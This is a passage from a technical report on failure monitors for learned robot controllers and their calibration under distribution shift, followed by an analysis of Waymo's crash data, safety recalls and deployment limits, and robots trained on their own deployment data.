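1. Engineers run the controller in the expected conditions until they have 99 successful runs. None of these runs may have helped to train the monitor.
2. For each run, they record the highest score that the monitor gave at any step.
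3. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the threshold.
4. In deployment, the monitor raises an alarm as soon as a score exceeds the threshold.

If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the runs are ranked. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm at some point during the run is 5%. With only 10 calibration runs, even setting the threshold at their highest score gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 11, or about 9%.

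The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineers might have collected. If their runs were unusually smooth, the threshold will be too low. The actual false-alarm rate is above 5% for about 44% of possible sets and above 8% for about 10% of them.

Conformal prediction in this form does not guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch. A monitor that scored each run at random would satisfy the guarantee and catch 5% of failures. The guarantee also stops applying once conditions change. If a new room raises every score, the monitor may interrupt every run, including those that would have succeeded. More calibration runs in the old room would make the threshold more precise without fixing either problem.

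### Results for STAC, FIPER and a world model

Agia calibrated STAC on 50 successful runs of the box-closing task. Across familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined, STAC caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 6% of successes. On unfamiliar boxes alone, it raised false alarms in 7% of successes, while the distance monitors flagged every success.

STAC did much worse when the controller was confidently wrong, for example when it stalled or put an object in the wrong place. In a test made up mostly of such failures, STAC caught 44%. Agia added a vision-language model that watched the video and judged whether the robot was making progress. STAC and the model together caught 93%, with 7 percentage points more false alarms. The model took 14 seconds on average to reply, which is too slow to prevent a collision but fast enough for a robot that is stuck. On a real robot that pushed a chair,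 STAC caught 8 of 10 failures and the combination caught all 10, each with one false alarm in 10 successes.

FIPER raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the planned actions have high entropy. Römer and colleagues tested it on five tasks, two of them with real robots, and varied both the threshold and the rule for combining the signals:

| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged |
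|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Conformal | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Looser | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal | Conformal | 98% | 82% |

The main results use the looser threshold, which gave earlier alarms but has no guarantee. Even the conformal threshold flagged a larger share of successes than its targets, which ranged from 1% to 10%. The tests included successes in altered scenes, which the guarantee doesn't cover, and the researchers used the same runs to train one of the signals and to set its threshold.

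In the main comparison, FIPER had an average accuracy of 78% and STAC 68%, where accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raised an alarm and the share of successful runs that didn't. STAC scored 71% on block-pushing data from Agia's own study, though it had scored over 90% in that study. Römer and colleagues chose each method's settings to favor early alarms, which may explain part of the difference. They also found that adding up scores over a whole run, as STAC normally does, improves accuracy but delays the alarm. Failed runs last longer, so their totals keep growing.

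STAC's performance also depends on the controller. *SAFE* reports the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. On tasks left out of the monitors' training, STAC's AUC was 0.85 with the controller π0-FAST but 0.48 with π0, which is no better than guessing. A team that replaces its controller therefore has to retest its monitor.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a world model on two-armed robots that handle cables in a data centre. The model works on images compressed by a pretrained network, so it needs only about 570,000 trainable parameters of its own. A detector based on the model's uncertainty correctly identified 95.1% of failures and 87.9% of successes, for an overall accuracy of 92.0%. One based on its prediction error was slightly less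 accurate, at 87.9% overall, perhaps because an uncertain prediction can turn out right by luck.

These percentages come from only nine failed runs and seven successful ones, averaged over different ways of dividing up the successful runs. A technician steered the robot remotely, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a learned controller's mistakes. In one failed run, the uncertainty rose sharply before the robot dropped the cable. It had also risen during harmless attempts to grasp a cable, which were rare in the training data.

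### Keeping a monitor reliable after a shift

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often thresholds met their false-alarm targets. They ran 14 trials on a set of simulated tasks, each time keeping some tasks out of training and calibration to serve as new ones. On familiar tasks, ordinary conformal thresholds met the target in 57% to 71% of trials, roughly as expected if the true false-alarm rate is above target for 44% of calibration sets. On new tasks, they met it in at most 21% of trials.

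The team's own monitor, VLA-TuG, also uses failed runs for calibration. It searches for a threshold that limits both false alarms and late or missed detections, with 90% confidence, and returns no threshold if the data can't support both limits. It returned none in 4 to 7 of the 14 trials, depending on the target. In the rest, both limits held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of trials and the detection limit in 57% to 90%. Some of the improvement may come from leaving out the hardest trials, but having no threshold is still more useful to an engineer than having one that doesn't work.

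In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare the monitor for distribution shift by adding distracting objects to scenes, rewording instructions and rerunning the controller under each change. They used these runs both to train a SAFE classifier and to set its threshold. They then tested it under larger changes, including new objects, tasks and lighting on a real robot arm.

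They report the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Controller and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real robot | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but on the real robot with π0, a monitor that raised an alarm on every run would have had a higher F1 score than either. About 58% of those runs failed, so most of the alarms would have been correct. F1 does not count successful runs that a monitor correctly leaves alone, so it is a poor measure of whether people could work with the monitor.

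Altering both the scenes and the instructions worked better than altering either alone. The approach still depends on guessing which kinds of change will occur in deployment, and Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it does not restore the conformal guarantee for other kinds.

### Controller size and internal activations

None of these studies trained one controller at several sizes to see whether its failures became easier to predict. *SAFE* compares different controllers on the same ten simulated tasks. On tasks left out of the classifier's training, one version of the classifier had an AUC of 0.73 for OpenVLA, 0.80 for π0-FAST and 0.73 for π0. OpenVLA is about twice as large as the other two, so these results show no sign that size helps, but the three controllers also differ in design and training.

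There is better evidence that training on robot actions makes a model's activations more informative about failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, fitted a linear formula that estimates from π0.5's activations how much of a task remains. Their monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls too far behind the pace of successful runs. Its AUC was 0.93 with π0.5's activations and 0.88 with those of PaliGemma, the image-and-text model on which π0.5 is built.

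They tried the same formula on Robometer, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on robot videos to estimate progress. Its AUC was 0.61, or 0.81 after further training on their tasks. PaliGemma is smaller, at 3 billion parameters, but the two models are too close in size and were trained too differently to isolate the effect of size.

Monitoring activations also worked better than measuring unfamiliarity on tasks the monitor hadn't trained on. The AUC of FIPER's unfamiliarity signal fell from 0.87 on all tasks to 0.66 on tasks left out of its training, while the progress monitor's AUC stayed at about 0.90. However, π0.5 had trained on all of these tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how well the monitors work when a task is also new to the controller.

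### What happens after an alarm

The simplest response is to stop. An arm above a table can usually stop safely, but a drone in flight or a car in fast traffic cannot. The robot can also back up and try again, or ask a person for help. Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp, to help choose the response. In one demonstration, software paused an arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom and steered it towards the target before the controller resumed. They did not measure how often such corrections succeed.

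A robot can also hand control to a simpler controller, such as a conventional program that lands a drone or stops a car. This works only if the alarm comes while the simpler controller can still recover. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 5.6 seconds and 77 metres to stop. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulated tests, with false alarms limited to 5%, a SAFE monitor caught 37% of failures by halfway through the run and 72% by the end. Many of the later alarms may only help limit the damage. The response also has to deal with the danger, and robotaxis have slowed for a hazard and then driven on.

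False alarms interrupt work that was going well. The canteen arm described earlier tried to pick up tableware about 1,430 times a day and failed about 40 times. A monitor that caught 90% of failures and flagged 5% of successes would raise 36 correct alarms and about 70 false ones each day. If a person spent a minute on each, the false alarms would take more than an hour a day. The 35% false-alarm rate from FIPER's looser threshold would produce nearly 490 false alarms a day.

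A better controller makes each alarm less likely to be correct. If the arm failed only 20 times a day, the same monitor would still raise about 70 false alarms but only 18 correct ones. The share of correct alarms would fall from about a third to a fifth. To keep that share at a third, the monitor's false-alarm rate would also have to fall by about half.

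## What deployed vehicles and robots have shown

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Yet between December 2025 and November 2026 it issued at least five safety recalls, for mistakes that included driving past school buses and into closed freeway lanes. A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles often encounters rare conditions, but they barely affect its average crash rate over that distance.

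Waymo is a useful case because it runs thousands of cars without drivers and must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The company owns all of the cars and carries out recalls by changing their software or the conditions in which they may drive, rather than by sending them back to a dealer.

### Crash rates against human drivers

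By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. On its safety web page, Waymo compares their injury crashes with an estimate for human drivers in the same areas:

| Area | Million miles | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
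| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less common, with about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. With only 3 events, the true rate could be nearly three times as high, but that would still be 85% below the human rate. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the 2022 US average as 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean only about 3.6 deaths over the same distance.

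Waymo's count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human estimate comes from police records, adjusted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so the human injury rate includes a correction for them. Without that correction, the overall reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The human estimate also leaves out freeways, where several of the recent failures occurred.

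Waymo carries out this analysis itself, but its crash reports are public, so other researchers can check it. Waymo has also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re to compare insurance claims (Quartz, 2026). According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety aids.

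*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses public reports from every driverless operator to compare the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage figures. In Waymo's own data, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up 8% of injury crashes, compared with 39% of those expected of human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48%, compared with 17%, even though Waymo had only about half as many as expected of human drivers. The paper's comparison can't measure overall safety, but both it and Waymo's data show the same types of crashes becoming relatively rarer.

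The overall reduction has hardly changed as the fleet has grown. Earlier research put it at 80% after 7.1 million miles. Waymo reported 82% after about 170 million miles, and again after 220 million (Waymo, 2026). These figures are cumulative, so they respond slowly to recent changes. If the injury rate had doubled between April and June 2026, the reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

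Waymo's scaling study found that simulated failures fell as training compute grew, but the crash data can't show whether larger models made the cars safer on the road. The data don't identify which model was driving. Waymo also changed its software, the cities it served and its fleet size over the same years, with no comparison group of cars left on the old software.

### What a new city does to the crash rate

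A new city brings external shift, such as different road layouts and driving habits. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's view that Atlanta, the newest area in the data, clearly illustrates safety carrying over to a new environment.

The percentage reductions are a poor test of whether the cars drive worse in some cities than in others, because the human crash rate varies more than threefold between cities. Waymo's own crash rate is more informative and varies only from 0.52 to 0.86. Atlanta's 0.81 is slightly above the fleet's average, but it is based on about seven crashes, so the true rate there could be from half to two and a half times that average. The cars are clearly safer than Atlanta's human drivers, but seven crashes are too few to show whether they drive worse there than in Phoenix.

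Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 on average over the same distance, and would have had none about 15% of the time by chance. Waymo's cars also use only roads that the company has mapped in advance, so the city was not entirely new to the system.

### Rare conditions inside a good average

If 1 mile in 10,000 takes a car through a condition it handles badly, and its injury-crash rate there is 100 times its usual 0.67 per million miles, its average rate rises by only 1%. If the rate there is 1,000 times the usual, the average rises by 10% and is still 80% below the human rate.

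Most of the incidents behind the recalls affected the average even less, because they involved no crash. A car that drives through a closed lane without crashing adds nothing to the crash count, even if it nearly hits a worker.

Whether engineers see a rare condition before the public does depends on how far they test. For a situation that arises once in ten million miles, and arises independently each time:

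| Distance driven | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 miles | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million miles | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 million miles | 1 | 63% |
| 51 million miles | 5 | 99% |
| 500 million miles | 50 | almost certain |

Waymo's fleet drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At that rate, it would meet a situation that occurs once every 10 million miles about every two and a half weeks. A test programme would need to drive about 30 million miles for a 95% chance of meeting that situation even once, and one encounter is not enough to train a controller or to estimate how often it fails.

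A growing fleet can have more accidents even as its accident rate per mile falls. If a fleet drives four times as far and halves its rate, it has twice as many accidents. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo's cars tripled in 2025 although the rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The same problem affects comparisons with Tesla. Most US crash reports for driver-assistance systems involve Tesla's. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this more to the number of Teslas on the road than to a higher risk per mile. A crash rate per mile would not settle the comparison either, because it measures the software together with the person who supervises it and corrects some of its mistakes. Tesla's Cybercab is a closer match for Waymo's cars because it is a robotaxi. The Los Angeles Times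 reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, but that does not establish how risky the car is.

### A car that slowed for floodwater and drove on

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and continued. The company's account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the filing for a recall of 3,791 vehicles in May. An alarm for unfamiliar input would probably have added little, because the software had already detected the hazard but responded to it wrongly.

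Waymo began the interim remedy on the day of the incident. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving at times and places with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. These April limits apparently did not cover every flood. In May Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

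### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's robotaxis began using California freeways in November 2025, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts. Freeways have higher speeds and a kind of construction zone that city streets lack, with long rows of cones and closed ramps. The cars soon had trouble with them:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter construction zones in Phoenix |
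| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco area |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume with new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo from its freeways |

The first 13 entries led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second problem could happen even with perfect recognition, because a closed lane is often empty and a controller that puts too much weight on keeping clear of other cars may steer into it. The update addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone.

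The 11 later incidents show that the fix was incomplete, but not whether it helped. Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, so its cars may have passed many more closures than in the spring. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of closures they passed, or at least their freeway mileage, and the June filing includes neither. California's Department of Motor Vehicles considered the repeated entries reason enough to act, because people were working in those zones.

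The first 13 entries happened on only three days, with one on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Every car in a fleet can run the same software, so a closure that misleads one car can mislead the next. Suppose 100 cars pass each closure and 1% of all passes end in a mistake. If mistakes are independent, about one car goes wrong at a typical closure. If the layout of the cones decides the outcome, the same 1% rate means that all 100 cars handle 99 closures correctly and enter the hundredth. A test with one car at each of 20 closures would then have an 82% chance of finding no mistakes, and sending more cars past the same closures wouldn't lower that chance.

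For bounding a failure rate, which requires independent trials, the 13 entries are closer to three observations than to 13.

### School buses, before and after the fix

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In late 2025 some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus, then set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles that December. It told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that two parts of its software had interacted badly.

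One part of Waymo's driving software keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how another part predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove it on to clear the way. The older part had been in use for some time without causing this behaviour, but the update changed its inputs even though the street was the same. An update to one component can therefore cause a distribution shift for a component that uses its output.

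It isn't clear from the filing whether either part was learned. Waymo's cars mix learned and hand-written software, and the cause field is blank in all three filings, although they describe the defects elsewhere. A wrong priority could come from a hand-written rule or a learned preference. None of these recalls is therefore a confirmed failure of a learned controller.

Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after the installation. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

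A majority of incidents after the fix is weaker evidence that the fix failed than it seems, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix included about nine months of school. At a constant monthly rate, 82% of incidents would have come after the fix even with no growth in the fleet. If the actual share was 60%, the monthly rate fell by two-thirds. Still, the fix was meant to stop this behaviour, and federal accident investigators at the NTSB are examining incidents in Austin from January 2026, two months after the fix.

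In October 2025, NHTSA opened its first investigation into Waymo vehicles passing stopped school buses after a single incident in Atlanta. CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus* reports that the agency already considered similar incidents highly likely as Waymo expanded.

### Limits on where and when the cars run

An operational design domain is the set of streets, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an automated vehicle may drive. Narrowing this domain reduces external shift without changing the controller. If heavy rain makes up 2% of driving and never appeared in training, it adds 0.02 to the total variation distance between training and deployment. Keeping the cars parked during heavy rain removes that part of the distance.

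The limits work best for conditions that someone can identify in advance. A planned road closure can go on the map, a storm is usually forecast, and school hours are predictable. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had met the Austin school district's request to stop running at pick-up and drop-off times.

Other conditions can arise almost anywhere. In one of the November incidents, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. A separate November recall followed a collision on 8 May. Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents* reports that the car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo could not have excluded that intersection on a map beforehand, so it had to change the software.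 It completed the update six months after the collision.

Partial limits can also miss cases they were meant to cover. On 6 November Waymo restricted the conditions its cars could drive in, to reduce their exposure to closed freeway lanes, but on 9 November its cars still entered closed lanes three times. Waymo then suspended all driverless freeway trips across the country. At the end of the month, this suspension was still the only remedy for the 4,488 vehicles in the new recall, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). A complete ban doesn't depend on predicting which lanes will be closed, but it makes many journeys slower.

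It also stops the collection of driverless data in the conditions where the controller most needs to improve. Waymo plans to continue testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. This would let the company record what the software does near a closure and how a person corrects it, though from far fewer cars.

### Robots trained on their own working days

Companies that deploy robots can use recordings of them at work to train the next controller. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts by two customers, Weave and Ultra, of using π0.6, the successor to π0.5. Weave's robots fold laundry for businesses, including a laundromat in San Francisco, and remote workers step in when a fold goes wrong.

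Weave compared two versions of π0.6, both fine-tuned for its laundry task. The version whose pretraining also included Weave's own data needed 50% fewer human interventions per load and missed two or more grasps in a row 42% less often.

Ultra's robots pack online orders in warehouses. One ran for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that figure is a share of working time, a person was in control for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Adding Ultra's data to pretraining increased the number of items packed per hour.

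Deployment data can help with both kinds of shift. It contains the customer's garments, boxes and lighting, which reduces external shift. It also contains situations caused by the robot's own mistakes. At Ultra, a person takes over when the model fails, and the correction becomes training data. This is much like DAgger, although Ultra's staff mostly handle states where something has gone wrong.

The companies that sell and use these robots wrote the accounts, and Weave doesn't say how many loads its percentages are based on. The comparison also doesn't include a version pretrained on the same amount of laundry data from somewhere else, so the gain could come from having more folding data or from having data from the right place. It also doesn't test whether the robots would perform better at an unfamiliar site. Weave could test this by running both versions in a laundromat that had contributed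 no recordings.

Larger robot fleets encounter rare problems more often, as larger fleets of cars do. At an assumed 150 items an hour, one packing robot would encounter a problem that arises once in 10,000 items about every eight shifts, while 200 robots would encounter it 24 times per shift. Ultra is aiming for hundreds of deployments. A packing failure usually causes a short delay and provides another training example, whereas a robotaxi in a closed freeway lane may endanger someone before a remote worker can respond.
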